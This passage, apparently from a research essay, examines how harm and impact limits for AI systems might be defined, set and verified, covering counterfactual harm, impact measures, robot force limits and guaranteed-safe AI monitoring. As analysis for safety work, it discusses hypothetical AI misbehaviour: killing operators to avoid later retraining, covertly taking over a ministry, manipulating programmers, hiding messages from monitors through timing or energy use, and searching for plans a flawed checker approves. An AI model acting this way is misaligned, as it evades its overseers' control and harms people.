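h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}.

In this formula, ā is the default action, y* is a result it might have had, and U is the value of a result to the person affected. The sum over all values of y* gives the average amount by which the person would have been better off under the default, counting zero wherever they would have been no better off.

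The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. The survival rates are equal, but half of the people Treatment 2 kills would have recovered without it. Treatment 2 therefore has an expected harm of 0.1 deaths per patient, and Treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0.

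This is a difficulty for any limit defined only by outcomes, because 20% of patients die under either treatment. Richens and colleagues prove a more general result about objectives that depend only on actions, circumstances and results. For any such objective, under mild conditions, some change in how actions lead to results would make an agent with that objective choose a needlessly harmful action, even after retraining. The theorem relies on their definition of harm, so someone who cares only about survival rates need not be persuaded by it. In practice, calculating the harm takes a causal model as well as data, because a trial that gave each treatment to thousands of patients would show the same survival rate for both.

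If the default is doing nothing, the AI's cure has a benefit of 1,000,000 lives and a harm of 10,000. The formula does not subtract the benefit from the harm, so saving some people does not permit the AI to kill others. But a cap of 50 on harm would also forbid the cure. Richens and colleagues instead use a penalty of λ times the harm, which would permit the cure for any λ below 99.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of well-being, d, in place of a default action. An event harms a person if it meets two conditions:

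- **H1.** The actual outcome is worth less to the person than d.
- **H2.** The event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

Under this definition, the harm is strict if it also meets a further condition, **H3**, that the alternative would not have led to something worse. The event counts as a cause under H2 if replacing it with the alternative, while holding some other facts as they actually were, leads to the better outcome. A companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), uses the same test of causation in measuring how much harm occurred.

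### When something else would have done the damage

In one of Bradley's cases, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so on the comparative account the heart attack did him no harm. Philosophers call this pre-emption. Beckers and colleagues handle it by holding fixed that the cannonball did not kill him. On that assumption, he would have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him.

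The same method helps with the two AIs. Suppose one system gives out all the treatment while its backup stands by. If investigators hold fixed the fact that the backup treated nobody, the 10,000 victims would have lived without the first system's action, so that action harmed them.

However, holding facts fixed can also lead to blaming an agent who made no difference. Richens and colleagues describe an officer who doesn't try to rescue a drowning soldier. One enemy sharpshooter shoots the soldier because there is no rescue, and another would have shot him if there had been one, so he would have died either way. But if investigators hold fixed the fact that the other sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have saved the soldier, and the officer counts as responsible for harm under the definition.

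Richens and colleagues prefer to let the investigator choose which chains of cause and effect to include. They give two stories with the same causal structure. In one, Alice steals a dollar from Bob, which happens to stop Eve from stealing two. In the other, Alice shoots Bob to spare him from being tortured to death by Eve. Most people would say that Alice harmed Bob in the robbery, but many would deny that she harmed him in the shooting. No formula that uses only the causal structure and the ranking of outcomes can produce both judgements. Beckers and colleagues reply that a free choice of causal chains lets the investigator tailor the answer. Both objections, to a fixed formula and to a free choice, seem right. They are more serious for a machine's specification than for a court, because the drafters must choose the causal chains before they know the case.

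How an outcome is classified also depends on which alternatives the model includes. Beckers and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that will hit a stationary vehicle in eight seconds. Its designers assume that a driver needs ten seconds to take over, so the car steers into a safety fence without alerting its passenger, Bob, who is injured. If the only alternative was to do nothing, the injury was harm but not strict harm, because the collision would have been worse. Bob believes he could have swerved safely if the car had alerted him. If he is right, and the model includes an alert as an option, the harm was strict.

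### Failing to help

Suppose Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs and decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so Batman's decision counts as harm under the simple comparative account. Most people would say that Batman failed to benefit Robin but did not harm him. Richens and colleagues get this answer by making "give nothing" the default action, and Beckers and colleagues get it by setting the default well-being at Robin's level without the clubs.

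But most of the moral judgment then lies in choosing the default. Beckers and colleagues compare a customer who leaves no tip in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, with one who does the same in a European country where nobody expects them. The causes and effects are identical, but only the American waiter ends up worse off than under a reasonable default. Likewise, if an AI in charge of giving hospital patients their medicine gives them none, the harm is zero when the default is doing nothing, but the resulting deaths count as harm when the default is following medical guidelines.

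Following guidelines is not a safe default for every purpose. If a doctor prescribes the recommended drug and the patient dies of a rare allergic reaction, the doctor took the default action, so under the formula of Richens and colleagues the drug did no harm. Beckers and colleagues consider this plainly wrong. The reply is that someone who asks whether the drug harmed the patient is using a different default, no treatment. That is reasonable in conversation, but a drafter would have to specify in advance which default applies to which question.

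Counting harm person by person raises a problem even when everyone agrees on the default. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, discusses Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill's "paralysis argument". Everyday actions slightly change when people conceive children, which changes who is born, and those people will suffer and cause harm. The argument concludes that if causing harm is much worse than allowing harm or failing to provide benefits, then people should do as little as possible.

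Counting deaths raises a similar difficulty. A delivery robot that holds up traffic for five seconds may change which people die on the roads over the following years. The total number of deaths might stay the same, but the formula would count every victim who would have lived without the delay.

D'Alessandro endorses a reply by the philosopher Charlotte Unruh, that causing harm is no worse than allowing it when the behaviour raises nobody's risk beforehand. Drafters could build this into a limit by adding up increases in risk:

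Σ max(0, pᵢ(a) − pᵢ(ā)),

where pᵢ is person i's chance of dying. The robot now scores about zero. So does the cure, if a billion people were equally exposed and the treatment lowered each person's risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000.

But the result depends on what the AI knows. Suppose it must deliver the treatment through the water supply, and a genetic test could identify the 10,000 people who will react badly. Their risk would rise from 1 in 1,000 to certainty, and the sum from 0 to 9,990. If the AI couldn't protect them, the limit would give it a reason not to run the test.

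### Responsibility for what other people do

A pure outcome constraint has no baseline, so it makes the AI responsible for what everyone does. More than 400,000 people are murdered each year. An AI that had to keep that number below 50 would need to watch almost everybody and stop nearly every murder before it happened.

Richens and colleagues give a small-scale example of the same motive. Alice has $80 in the stock market and asks an AI assistant to manage it. An assistant that dislikes variation in her return will shrink or even cancel the investment, and it never chooses a trade that would add $10 for certain. It treats the market's swings as though it had caused them. An assistant that is penalized only for losses it causes, measured against leaving the investment alone, never lowers her expected return.

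In 2022, Dalrymple proposed a "night watchman", a single dominant AI that would police other AIs to guarantee its citizens a basic level of security, and do nothing more. Everyone could then have their own AI, because the watchman would prevent these systems from going to war. The watchman's score would depend only on the citizen whose boundaries suffered the worst violation or who fell furthest short of basic resources, so it could not make up for neglecting one person by helping many others. But if one murder is unavoidable and nothing scores lower than a murder, preventing a second would not raise the score. Dalrymple acknowledged the larger danger that everything would be lost if the watchman ever failed.

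Dalrymple's 2022 proposal for an open agency architecture, published under the name davidad, would at first count only the counterfactual effects of the AI's own actions. A footnote explains that this would last for a fixed period after deployment, while the AI builds infrastructure on a planetary scale. After that, the limits would apply to the whole world, whoever caused the harm. This makes the limits easier to meet at first, since a new system could not prevent every act of violence on Earth. It also means that the AI would spend the first period preparing to meet limits that include other people's violence. Dalrymple now describes the draft as largely outdated, and his 2024 thesis uses the comparison with inaction.

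The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 does not give Claude the role of policing others. Its firm rules are act constraints, which restrict Claude's own actions rather than give it goals to promote. Claude must never help anyone create a biological weapon capable of mass casualties, but the rule does not require it to stop others from creating one. Claude can therefore obey all the firm rules at once by refusing.

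Limiting responsibility to the AI's own conduct does not settle how to weigh its present conduct against its future conduct. Philosophers have long asked whether a person who must not kill may kill one innocent person to prevent others from killing five. The usual answer is that the rule concerns each person's own conduct, so preventing killings by others does not justify breaking it. D'Alessandro points out that some versions of this answer allow an agent to break a rule now to prevent itself from breaking it more often later.

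Suppose an AI with a cap on the deaths it causes predicts that its operators will turn it into a weapon that kills 1,000 people. Killing ten operators today would lower its lifetime total. Anthropic's constitution rules this out by requiring Claude to keep its firm rules now, even if it will predictably be retrained to break one later. An outcome constraint on a long trajectory allows such killings unless the drafters also limit the deaths in each shorter period within it.

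### What counts as doing nothing

Nora Ammann, Dalrymple's successor at ARIA, kept that comparison in her May 2026 thesis but did not define its "do-nothing counterfactual" any further. Doing nothing is easy to picture for a system that writes reports, but Lindner and colleagues point out that a system in continuous control of a car on a motorway will probably crash if it does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues had already noticed that, under stepwise inaction, spilling coffee on the seats would not count against the car's AI, because the crash would have spilled it too. Comparing with inaction from the start of the AI's control doesn't help if the car was already moving when the AI took over from a human.

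Ammann's thesis mentions balancing an electricity grid as a possible application. Suppose an AI's plan for the coming year would lead to 20 deaths, from short power cuts that stop medical equipment in people's homes. If doing nothing means that the controls freeze, a blackout might kill 200 people, and the plan would save 180 lives. If doing nothing means that engineers run the grid as they did before the AI arrived, with two deaths a year, the plan would cause 18 additional deaths. Armstrong and Levinstein would instead compare the plan with a world in which nobody had switched the AI on. In that world, the operator might have bought a rival's software.

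Even if everyone agreed to compare the AI's plan with the engineers running the grid, the comparison would not stay fixed. After ten years without practice, the engineers might run the grid so badly that 30 people died each year. The AI's plan, with its 20 deaths, would then count as an improvement.

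## How much useful work the limits would forbid

The easiest way for an AI to satisfy a limit that compares its actions with inaction is to do nothing. Limits that allowed nothing else would be safe but useless, and developers who adopted them would lose business to rivals who did not. A workable list of limits has to rule out catastrophes and still allow the work that people want from a powerful AI.

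### Shah's three-way conflict

Rohin Shah argued that an impact measure can hardly achieve three aims at once:

- **Independence from human values.** Nobody has to tell the AI what people care about.
- **Safety.** The limit stops every catastrophic plan.
- **Usefulness.** The AI can still do valuable work.

Shah expected a strong trade-off between usefulness and the other two aims, and he thought that designers had mostly ignored it. He said that he had not proved this, or even argued for it strongly enough that everyone should believe it, but he wanted anyone who proposed a new measure to explain why the trade-off did not apply to it.

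One of Shah's examples shows that the first two aims are easy to achieve alone. Suppose a task is worth at most 1, doing nothing is worth 0, and a measure penalizes every plan by 2 except doing nothing. Even a perfect plan scores −1, so the AI does nothing. The measure contains no information about human values, and it prevents every catastrophe the AI could cause by acting. Alex Turner, who led the work on attainable utility preservation (AUP), had published a list of requirements for a good measure. Shah pointed out that this useless penalty met all of them except the requirement that the measure be a natural concept. A designer could even disguise the penalty by adding 2 to a more sophisticated one.

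Shah's deeper reason was that impact and value are different. If people had cared enough about never losing to a machine at the board game Go, he said, the program AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe with tiny physical effects. Turner objected that nobody could refute this argument, because Shah could imagine values that made any small event terrible. Turner asked for a realistic catastrophe with a low impact, and said he had yet to see one.

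In her AXRP interview, Krakovna agreed with Shah that an impact measure probably cannot be both useful and independent of human values. She recalled Armstrong's example of a robot that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool, which matters only if the water was special in some way. She was unsure how much she liked this example, and she did not think independence from values was very important. Designers could build preferences into a measure by choosing which features of the world it covers or how heavily each lost option counts. She conceded that this might be no easier than teaching an AI human values, but people might find a separate penalty for impact easier to understand and inspect.

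### Four plans and one cap

Suppose that drafters cap the number of people whom an AI's plan may physically affect, and that the AI could carry out any of these plans:

| Plan | People physically affected | Do people want it? |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccinate most of the world | 5 billion | Yes |
| Build a flood barrier for a city | 1 million | Yes |
| Poison a city's water supply | 1 million | No |
| Covertly take over a government ministry | 200 | No |

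Any cap low enough to stop both bad plans, the poisoning and the takeover, also stops both good ones, the vaccination and the flood barrier. A cap of 500,000 stops the poisoning, the vaccination and the flood barrier but allows the takeover. Stopping the takeover as well requires a cap below 200, which rules out almost any public project. A cap of 5 billion allows all four plans.

More precise counting would not help, because the barrier protects the same million people that the poisoning makes ill.

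### Several limits at once

Drafters can set several caps and require a plan to satisfy all of them. The caps can separate good plans from bad ones if, and only if, each bad plan has at least one capped quantity that is higher than in any good plan. Drafters then set each cap at the highest value that a good plan needs. The following invented figures can be used to check the condition on three other quantities.

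| Plan | People seriously harmed | Official accounts the AI operates | Messages it sends in someone else's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | 5,000 | 40,000 | 0 |
| Flood barrier | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| Poisoned water | 300,000 | 3 | 0 |
| Takeover | 0 | 200 | 900 |

A cap of 5,000 on serious harm stops the poisoning and allows the vaccination, which causes one serious reaction per million people. A cap on official accounts cannot stop the takeover without also blocking the vaccination, which needs access to far more accounts to keep its records. A ban on sending messages in someone else's name stops the takeover, and neither of the good plans needs such messages. Together, the harm cap and the message ban stop the poisoning and the takeover while allowing both good plans, which the cap on people affected cannot do.

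A cap of 5,000 would allow the vaccination system, but it is a hundred times the figure in California's SB 53 and would also permit an AI to harm 4,900 people for no good reason. Drafters could reduce this problem by setting a separate cap for each task, so that only the vaccination system has one this high.

The takeover is harder to deal with, because the ban on forged messages is an act constraint. An AI could get around it by persuading the minister to issue genuine orders. The drafters would then need a quantity that is higher in a takeover than in an ordinary change of policy. The two differ in whether the minister understood what was happening and remained free to refuse, and no instrument measures that.

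### Turner's replies

Turner thought Shah was too quick to generalise. Earlier researchers had also believed some problems with impact measures were insoluble, and AUP seemed to have solved several of them. Turner argued that building an AI that does only small things should not require a full account of human values. For example, a robot that is bolted to a bench and can lift only one kilogram cannot cause a famine, so its designers do not have to teach it why famines are bad.

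According to Turner, nobody had found a goal that AUP prevented an AI from pursuing in a low-impact way. AUP only ruled out some methods. Shah tentatively suggested designing a robot to care for elderly people as a counterexample. His reasons included the possibility that the design would help somebody build a dangerous AI. A penalty strict enough to prevent the AI from giving such help would also prevent it from designing the robot, while a looser penalty might permit a catastrophe.

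Turner and Shah also disagreed about whether AUP was independent of human values. Turner expected that an action people disliked would make them more likely to switch the agent off, which would increase the penalty. Shah replied that if this effect was strong, AUP was a way of learning values. And even an AI that knew people wanted it to stop an asteroid could not do so, because the effects would be too large.

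Turner later suggested, with low confidence, that designers could have two of three things: large effects, no ontology given in advance, and few assumptions about values. An ontology here is a description of the kinds of things the world contains, such as people and power stations. He thought AUP could achieve small good effects without an ontology or much information about values. He also thought an AI given an ontology might achieve large good effects and avoid catastrophe while knowing little about human preferences. The person he was answering said they would be surprised if this were true.

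Dalrymple's programme depends on something like that last combination, since its drafters define terms such as "person" and "injury" in advance. The four plans give this approach some support, because a definition of serious harm was enough to separate the poisoning from the vaccination. The takeover is evidence against it, because the drafters would also have to define legitimate authority, and that definition would be much closer to a theory of values.

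### Setting the allowance

Armstrong and Levinstein feared that there might be no safe amount of impact to allow. Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2020), in *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?*, found a condition under which there is one. His AI chooses the plan with the highest value of

utility − impact/A,

where A is an allowance for impact, which designers raise slowly from a very small value.

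Suppose a useful plan has a utility of 0.6 and an impact of 2. A catastrophic plan has an impact of 30 but a utility of 1, because the AI's utility function is flawed. The AI prefers the useful plan to doing nothing once A exceeds 3.3 and doesn't choose the catastrophic plan until A exceeds 70, so the designers have a wide range of safe values. But if the catastrophic plan had an impact of only 2.5, the AI would choose it as soon as A exceeded 2.5, and no value of A would make it choose the useful plan.

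Turner proves a general version for utilities between 0 and 1. Suppose every catastrophe has at least ten times the impact of any reasonable plan, and the best and worst reasonable plans differ by at least 0.3 in utility. Then, once the AI first finds a reasonable plan, A can triple before any catastrophe becomes the AI's best option. He warns that the designers must start A at a tiny value, such as the impact of making one paperclip, because the guarantee is only about ratios.

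The four plans fail this condition badly if impact means the number of people affected. The smallest catastrophe affects 200 people and the largest useful plan affects 5 billion, so the ratio is 1 to 25 million instead of at least 10 to 1. AUP would probably give the takeover a higher score, because controlling a ministry greatly changes what an AI can do, but so would running a worldwide vaccination campaign. Turner's theorem shows how to set the allowance once somebody has a measure on which catastrophes score far higher than useful work, and finding that measure is the problem Shah described.

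### Lists of allowed consequences

Another way to make room for useful work is to limit an AI's total impact but exempt consequences that people have approved. In Arbital's example of the cancer cure, these could include patients noticing that they feel healthier and a larger population using more resources. The AI would minimize its other effects. For the AI that paints cars pink, the exemption would cover owners noticing the new colour. Without it, the AI might interfere with people's eyesight so that nobody noticed.

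Yudkowsky thinks the list might be short for any one task. However, an omission can lead the AI to do harm, as well as making it less useful. If the drafters forgot to list "cured patients go back to work", an AI that minimised its other effects would have a reason to prefer a cure that left people too weak to work.

A general rule could make the list unnecessary. Exempting every consequence of the finished task would allow too much, as the self-replicating cancer cure showed, so Yudkowsky considers a rule that allows a consequence if most ways of doing the task would produce it. For example, most ways of painting cars pink lead people to notice the colour, but only a few lead to microscopic machines that spread. This rule doesn't refer to what people want, but it gives the wrong answer for an AI that has to shut down a nuclear power plant. If most ways of shutting down the plant released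 a little radioactivity, the rule would allow the release, but people would want the AI to prevent it.

The rule fails because people want to exempt the consequences they find acceptable, and "acceptable" is a value judgement. If people list the acceptable consequences by hand, they make those judgements themselves, and each task needs only a few. This is practical for a cancer cure, but much less so for a general assistant that does thousands of different tasks a day. The AI would also benefit from persuading its programmers to approve more consequences, so the programmers would have to design it not to try.

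### Robots that work beside people

Machines already do a great deal of useful work under physical limits. Factories used to keep industrial robots in cages, but some robots now share a workspace with people. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) cites studies in which teams of people and robots completed a production cycle in as little as half the time people needed without robots.

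The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) sets the current rules for these robots in the second edition of ISO 10218-2. This edition replaced the 2011 one in February 2025 and incorporated most of ISO/TS 15066, a separate specification for robots that work with people. An annex gives maximum forces and pressures for 29 regions of the body. The figures are the same as in the older specification, according to Zanella and colleagues, and rest largely on a University of Mainz study that measured the pressure at which 100 healthy adults began to feel pain. For impacts of less than half a second, the limits are at least twice as high. The annex is only guidance, but Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* that the standard now requires companies to measure the forces and pressures of contact.

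Engineers convert a force limit into a speed limit by treating the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them. If F is the maximum force, k is the stiffness of the body part, and m_R and m_H are the effective masses of the robot and the body part, the highest permitted speed is

v = (F/√k) · √(1/m_R + 1/m_H).

The older specification gives a forearm an effective mass of 2 kg. With an illustrative force limit of 300 newtons, a stiffness of 40,000 newtons per metre and a robot mass of 8 kg, the robot may move at up to about 1.2 metres per second. Halving the robot's mass raises this to 1.3. Where pressure limits the speed, doubling the contact area from one square centimetre to two doubles the permitted speed. Designers can therefore make a robot faster without relaxing the limit by making it lighter and rounder.

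These limits still reduce output. Zanella and colleagues note that a company could meet the standards simply by keeping its robot switched off, as in Shah's example. They also criticise the usual formula for a robot's effective mass, which adds half its moving mass to its payload. This estimate is often too high, which slows the robot unnecessarily, but in some positions it is too low, which allows the robot to hit too hard.

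Hartmann and colleagues note that fast work often goes better if the robot avoids contact altogether. Suppose a robot arm moves at 1 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react to an approaching person and then brakes steadily for 0.3 seconds. It travels 0.25 metres before it stops, while a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.64 metres. The robot must therefore react when the person is still 0.89 metres away, plus a margin for sensor errors. At any greater distance, it can work at full speed.

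### Cars, grids and molecules

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people can define safety for a whole self-driving car even if they cannot define correct behaviour for each of its parts. For example, nobody can write an exact rule for which images show a pedestrian, but the requirement that the car not hit anyone is clear enough. They suggest that the car follow a full set of driving rules in situations its designers have modelled, and that a backup system keep it to a smaller core of rules everywhere else.

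On an electricity grid, safety limits would forbid almost no useful work, because staying within them is a large part of running the grid. The frequency falls when demand exceeds supply and rises when supply exceeds demand, and British law normally requires it to stay between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz. An AI could control the power stations in any way that keeps the frequency, the voltages and the load on each line within their limits.

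Limits on the toxicity of molecules would forbid more useful work. For automated medical research, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a bound on how much disease or damage a proposed molecule could cause. A simple cap on toxicity would exclude botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known, which doctors use in tiny doses to treat muscle spasms. Drafters could instead require the lethal dose to be many times the medical dose, which would allow the drug. That rule would protect patients, but it would not stop someone from collecting enough of it to use as a poison.

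Several features make the robot a much easier case than the molecule. Only a short chain of causes connects its motors to a worker's arm. Instruments can measure the force directly, and experiments have shown roughly how much force causes pain. If anything goes wrong, the robot can usually stop, whereas a car on a motorway or a power grid in use needs a backup controller. The ISO standard also covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public and where the operators are working adults. It does not apply to medical, military or household robots. A new molecule, by contrast, may behave unpredictably in the body, and its maker can't control who uses it once it leaves the laboratory.

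Even the robot limits depend on values, since somebody chose the onset of pain as the threshold instead of the onset of injury. But that choice produced a short table of numbers that engineers around the world can use. The limits are also meant to prevent bruises and crushed fingers, not every catastrophe. These successes are compatible with Shah's conflict, because the engineers got useful machines by making a few value judgements and giving up the aim of preventing everything.

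### Reducing the risk from other AI systems

Limits on one AI do not protect anyone from another developer's AI, so some researchers hope that a safe AI could reduce this danger too. Yudkowsky calls a decisive step of this kind a pivotal act. He observes that its success would have an enormous impact, since it could change the future of many galaxies. If an AI required to limit its impact counted this effect, it would have a reason to carry out the plan in a way likely to fail.

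A participant in the discussion between Shah and Turner objected more generally that people want AI to help them design and enforce agreements on dangerous technologies, build safer AI and improve their institutions. The participant saw no reason to think that disasters would have a larger objective impact than these intended effects. Limits on impact would suit a situation where people had already decided not to transform the world and feared only doing so by accident, but the participant thought that situation unlikely.

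Turner replied that limits would at least restrict how far any one AI could push the world in a particular direction. He said they might also make it safe to build oracles, AI systems that only answer technical questions, and that people could use the answers to solve the remaining problems. He acknowledged that this use of an oracle would not count as low-impact under a simple measure, and said he planned to explain how to get around this.

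How much useful work a limit forbids depends mainly on whether it counts what people do with an AI's answers. Suppose an AI rewrites the control software for 10,000 waterworks and proves that the new programs are free of certain security flaws. If the operators install them, 500 million people will depend on the AI's work, and a limit that counts those people forbids the project. Ignoring what happens after the AI answers would allow the project, but it would also allow advice that persuades a minister to hand over a ministry.

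Restricting the form of the AI's answers could separate these cases. An AI that may send only programs and proofs to an automatic checker has little opportunity to persuade anyone, and the checker rejects any program without a valid proof. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest several projects that could work this way, including translating old code into safer programming languages and replacing vulnerable software with verified versions. Each would remove weaknesses that a hostile AI might exploit, so a tightly limited AI could reduce the risk from other AIs.

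Better defences would not stop anyone from building a dangerous AI, however. Preventing that would take inspections, sanctions or control over the supply of chips. An AI that did the enforcing itself, like Dalrymple's proposed night watchman, would need so much power over people and other AI systems that few of the limits on resources or total impact would allow it. A more limited AI could design secure chips and inspection tools, but governments would still have to agree to use them.

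## Predicting and checking whether a limit is kept

A computer can check a proof about a program because the program and its specification are both mathematical objects. A limit on deaths concerns the physical world, so the verifier has to use a mathematical model of the world instead. Its proof can guarantee that an AI's plan would keep the limit only if that model is right.

### How errors in the model add up

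Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for how much such a proof is worth. Suppose a plan takes n steps, and at each step the world model has a probability of at most ε of going wrong. (Here ε is the model's error rate, not the amount of harm that people tolerate.) If the verifier proves that the plan keeps the limit in the model, the plan will keep it in reality with a probability of at least

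(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Even with an error rate of 0.001 per step, a model's guarantee falls to 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37, over 1,000 steps, and to less than 0.01 over 5,000. A 99% guarantee over 1,000 steps would require an error rate of about 0.00001.

The figure of 0.37 is a minimum, because many errors don't affect the prediction that matters. A model that gets a warehouse's temperature wrong by one degree can still correctly predict that nobody gets hurt. But the proof doesn't show how much higher the true probability is. For the port cranes, the permitted chance of injury was 0.0001 per year. Even with a flawless proof that the cranes never injure anyone in the model, the real chance of injury could be as high as 63% if the model had that error rate and the year took 1,000 steps.

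Errors become more dangerous when an AI searches for plans that the model will approve. Suppose the model wrongly approves one in every 1,000 dangerous plans. It would almost certainly catch a single dangerous plan, but an AI that tried 5,000 would find about five that pass.

Proponents reply that the model doesn't have to predict exactly what will happen. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* distinguishes accuracy from exactness. A model that predicts only that a machine's temperature will be below 50 degrees is accurate whether the temperature turns out to be 20 or 45. If the model's range of outcomes includes everything that could really happen, a proof that covers the whole range also holds in the world.

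Modellers still need a reason to believe that the range is wide enough. Ammann's example is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The hardest part to model was the soft rubber hitting the ball, and the engineers approximated it with three extra springs. The approximation was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but Ammann notes that nobody certified how large the error could be.

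### What counts as a person

A world model might describe positions, temperatures and chemical concentrations. "Person", "alive" and "injured" are not terms of physics, so a limit that uses them raises the grounding problem of how to connect them to physical states.

Drafters could define words like "alive" and "injured" in physical terms by hand, but simple definitions misclassify some cases. If "alive" means having a beating heart, the definition excludes a patient whose heart has been stopped for surgery and includes a brain-dead patient on a ventilator. If "injured" means having broken skin, it includes everyone who gets a vaccine injection and excludes people with a concussion. Each exception added to fix such cases makes the definition longer and gives a capable AI another place to look for loopholes.

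The usual alternative is to train a neural network on examples of people and injuries, as the framework's level 4 specifications do. But the limit then protects whatever the network classifies as a person. If the network learned from pictures of people standing and sitting, it might miss a worker asleep under a tarpaulin. The verifier would then approve a plan to drive a forklift over him, even though the proof was valid and the physical model could be perfect.

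False positives make the limit unusable. In a city of ten million, a classifier that wrongly labels one healthy person in 100,000 as injured would report 100 injuries on a day when nobody was hurt, which is twice California's threshold for a catastrophe.

Engineers can choose which kind of error a system is more likely to make. For example, a warehouse robot could stop for anything that might be a person, including coats and mannequins. This is a sensible precaution where stopping is safe and causes little disruption. But the robot still relies on a learned proxy for whether a person is present, and the physical definition was supposed to make learning from human examples unnecessary.

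### Allowing for whatever people might do

The world model also includes people as causes, because the effect of an AI's output often depends on how somebody reacts to it. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and understandable, and they note that such a model would itself amount to a human-level AI. They would therefore require the limit to hold whatever people might do, as with the dockworkers at the port.

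A worst-case model can predict a total far higher than any that is likely to occur. Suppose ten million households each have a three-kilowatt kettle, and each kettle has a 2% chance of being in use at a given moment. On average, the kettles draw 600 megawatts. If the households act independently, the total will almost always be within 1% of that. A worst-case model has to allow for all ten million kettles being on at once, which would draw 30,000 megawatts, roughly Great Britain's average electricity demand. A grid operator would sensibly use the average, with an allowance for events such as half-time in a football final, when households stop acting independently.

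Averages don't help when the outcome depends on one person. If an AI writes to a minister, the minister might respond by handing over control of the ministry. A rule that required every possible reaction to be safe would therefore forbid the message. Allowing it because ministers rarely do such things would require a model of how persuasive the message is. Ammann accepts that the approach is less suited to problems that depend on individual people in ways that don't average out. She also doubts that it is a promising way to build safe chatbots, and thinks it fits electricity grids, supply chains and industrial research better.

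She suggests limiting how much an AI can communicate if it might hide messages in its work. The AI would have to prove that its answer is correct and that no other answer is. It could then only give that answer or decline, a choice that conveys at most one bit. A thousand such choices convey at most 1,000 bits, about as much as 125 characters of text. If 1,024 designs were equally acceptable, a free choice among them would convey another 10 bits.

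This works best for mathematical questions. A bridge or a vaccine has a vast number of acceptable designs, and proving that one is the cheapest is usually much harder than finding a cheap one. A commenter on Ammann's post also pointed out that an AI might send information through its response time or energy use.

### Dickson's case against physical guarantees

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) is the most detailed attack on the whole idea. Dickson argues that mathematical proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody has a complete set of symbolic rules for biology or for a busy street.

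One of Dickson's examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to show that the landing software did not have certain kinds of internal bugs. They did not prove that the rover would land, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the software. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software. Because about half of all Mars missions have failed, removing every software fault might reduce the failure rate from 50% to 40%.

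He thinks the threats that matter most are much harder to model. He argues that to predict exactly how a new virus would affect people, researchers would have to simulate the virus and a human body over several years. In 2022, a leading team simulated a single, deliberately simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need the right starting data. When Google scientists mapped one-millionth of a human brain, the map took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a whole brain would take up 1.4 million petabytes.

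Dickson says that most of the proponents expect guaranteed failure rates of 0%. Agustín Martínez Suñé replied that a specification can include a probability of harm, so the approach only requires showing that this probability is small. He is right about the framework Dalrymple and colleagues published. Even a small probability has to come from a world model, though, so his reply answers the complaint about certainty but not the one about biology.

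Ammann responds to the biological objection by arguing that researchers might be able to show that a virus cannot infect people without the impossible simulation needed to predict how often a patient will cough. They could check each pairing of a protein the virus makes with a protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair lets the virus in, it can't infect people. Ten viral proteins and 3,000 human ones make 30,000 pairs, each involving a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius.

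The test would also forbid some gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work. It covers only one route to harm, so a virus that destroyed the world's wheat would pass. Even the narrower task may not be feasible. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compared proposals of this kind to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and noted that scientists don't know what much of human RNA does. Ammann concedes that her plan is too hard for current capabilities, and hopes that AI will speed up the science.

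Omohundro defended safe DNA machines differently in a comment on Ammann's post. He wrote that a biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the machine would make only those. He and Tegmark had never proposed that a computer should work out which DNA is dangerous. This is much easier to verify, because the list is an act constraint on the machine. But the proof would show only that the machine keeps to the list, and the board would still have to predict what each sequence does.

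### Watching for errors

Some errors matter less if an operator can notice them in time. Ammann proposes a monitor that compares what happens with what the model predicted, and a simpler backup controller that takes over when the two diverge.

Suppose a chemical reactor must stay below 100 degrees, and the backup controller can always bring it down safely from any temperature below 90. An AI controller runs the reactor more efficiently but can raise the temperature by up to 3 degrees per step. The verifier only has to check two steps ahead, rather than prove that the AI will behave well all year. At 83 degrees, the reactor could reach 89 in two steps, so the AI may continue. At 85, it could reach 91, so the backup takes over.

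Monitoring is a good answer to the (1 − ε)ⁿ problem, because fresh measurements correct the model before its errors build up. Some errors may still develop too fast for the monitor, or go undetected by its sensors. Monitoring is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the model and monitoring tests the model. One critic of Ammann's post was therefore too quick to say that monitoring, though an excellent idea, would be pointless if anyone really had a guarantee.

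But the method needs a safe state to return to. A reactor has one, and so does a robot that can stop. Once a pathogen has escaped or a government has handed over its powers, there may be no backup controller. The same critic complained that advocates cite well-understood, closed domains to argue that guarantees are feasible, but cite dangerous general-purpose AI to argue that they are necessary. The examples support this complaint, since the methods work best on reactors and grids and worst on persuasion and engineered diseases.

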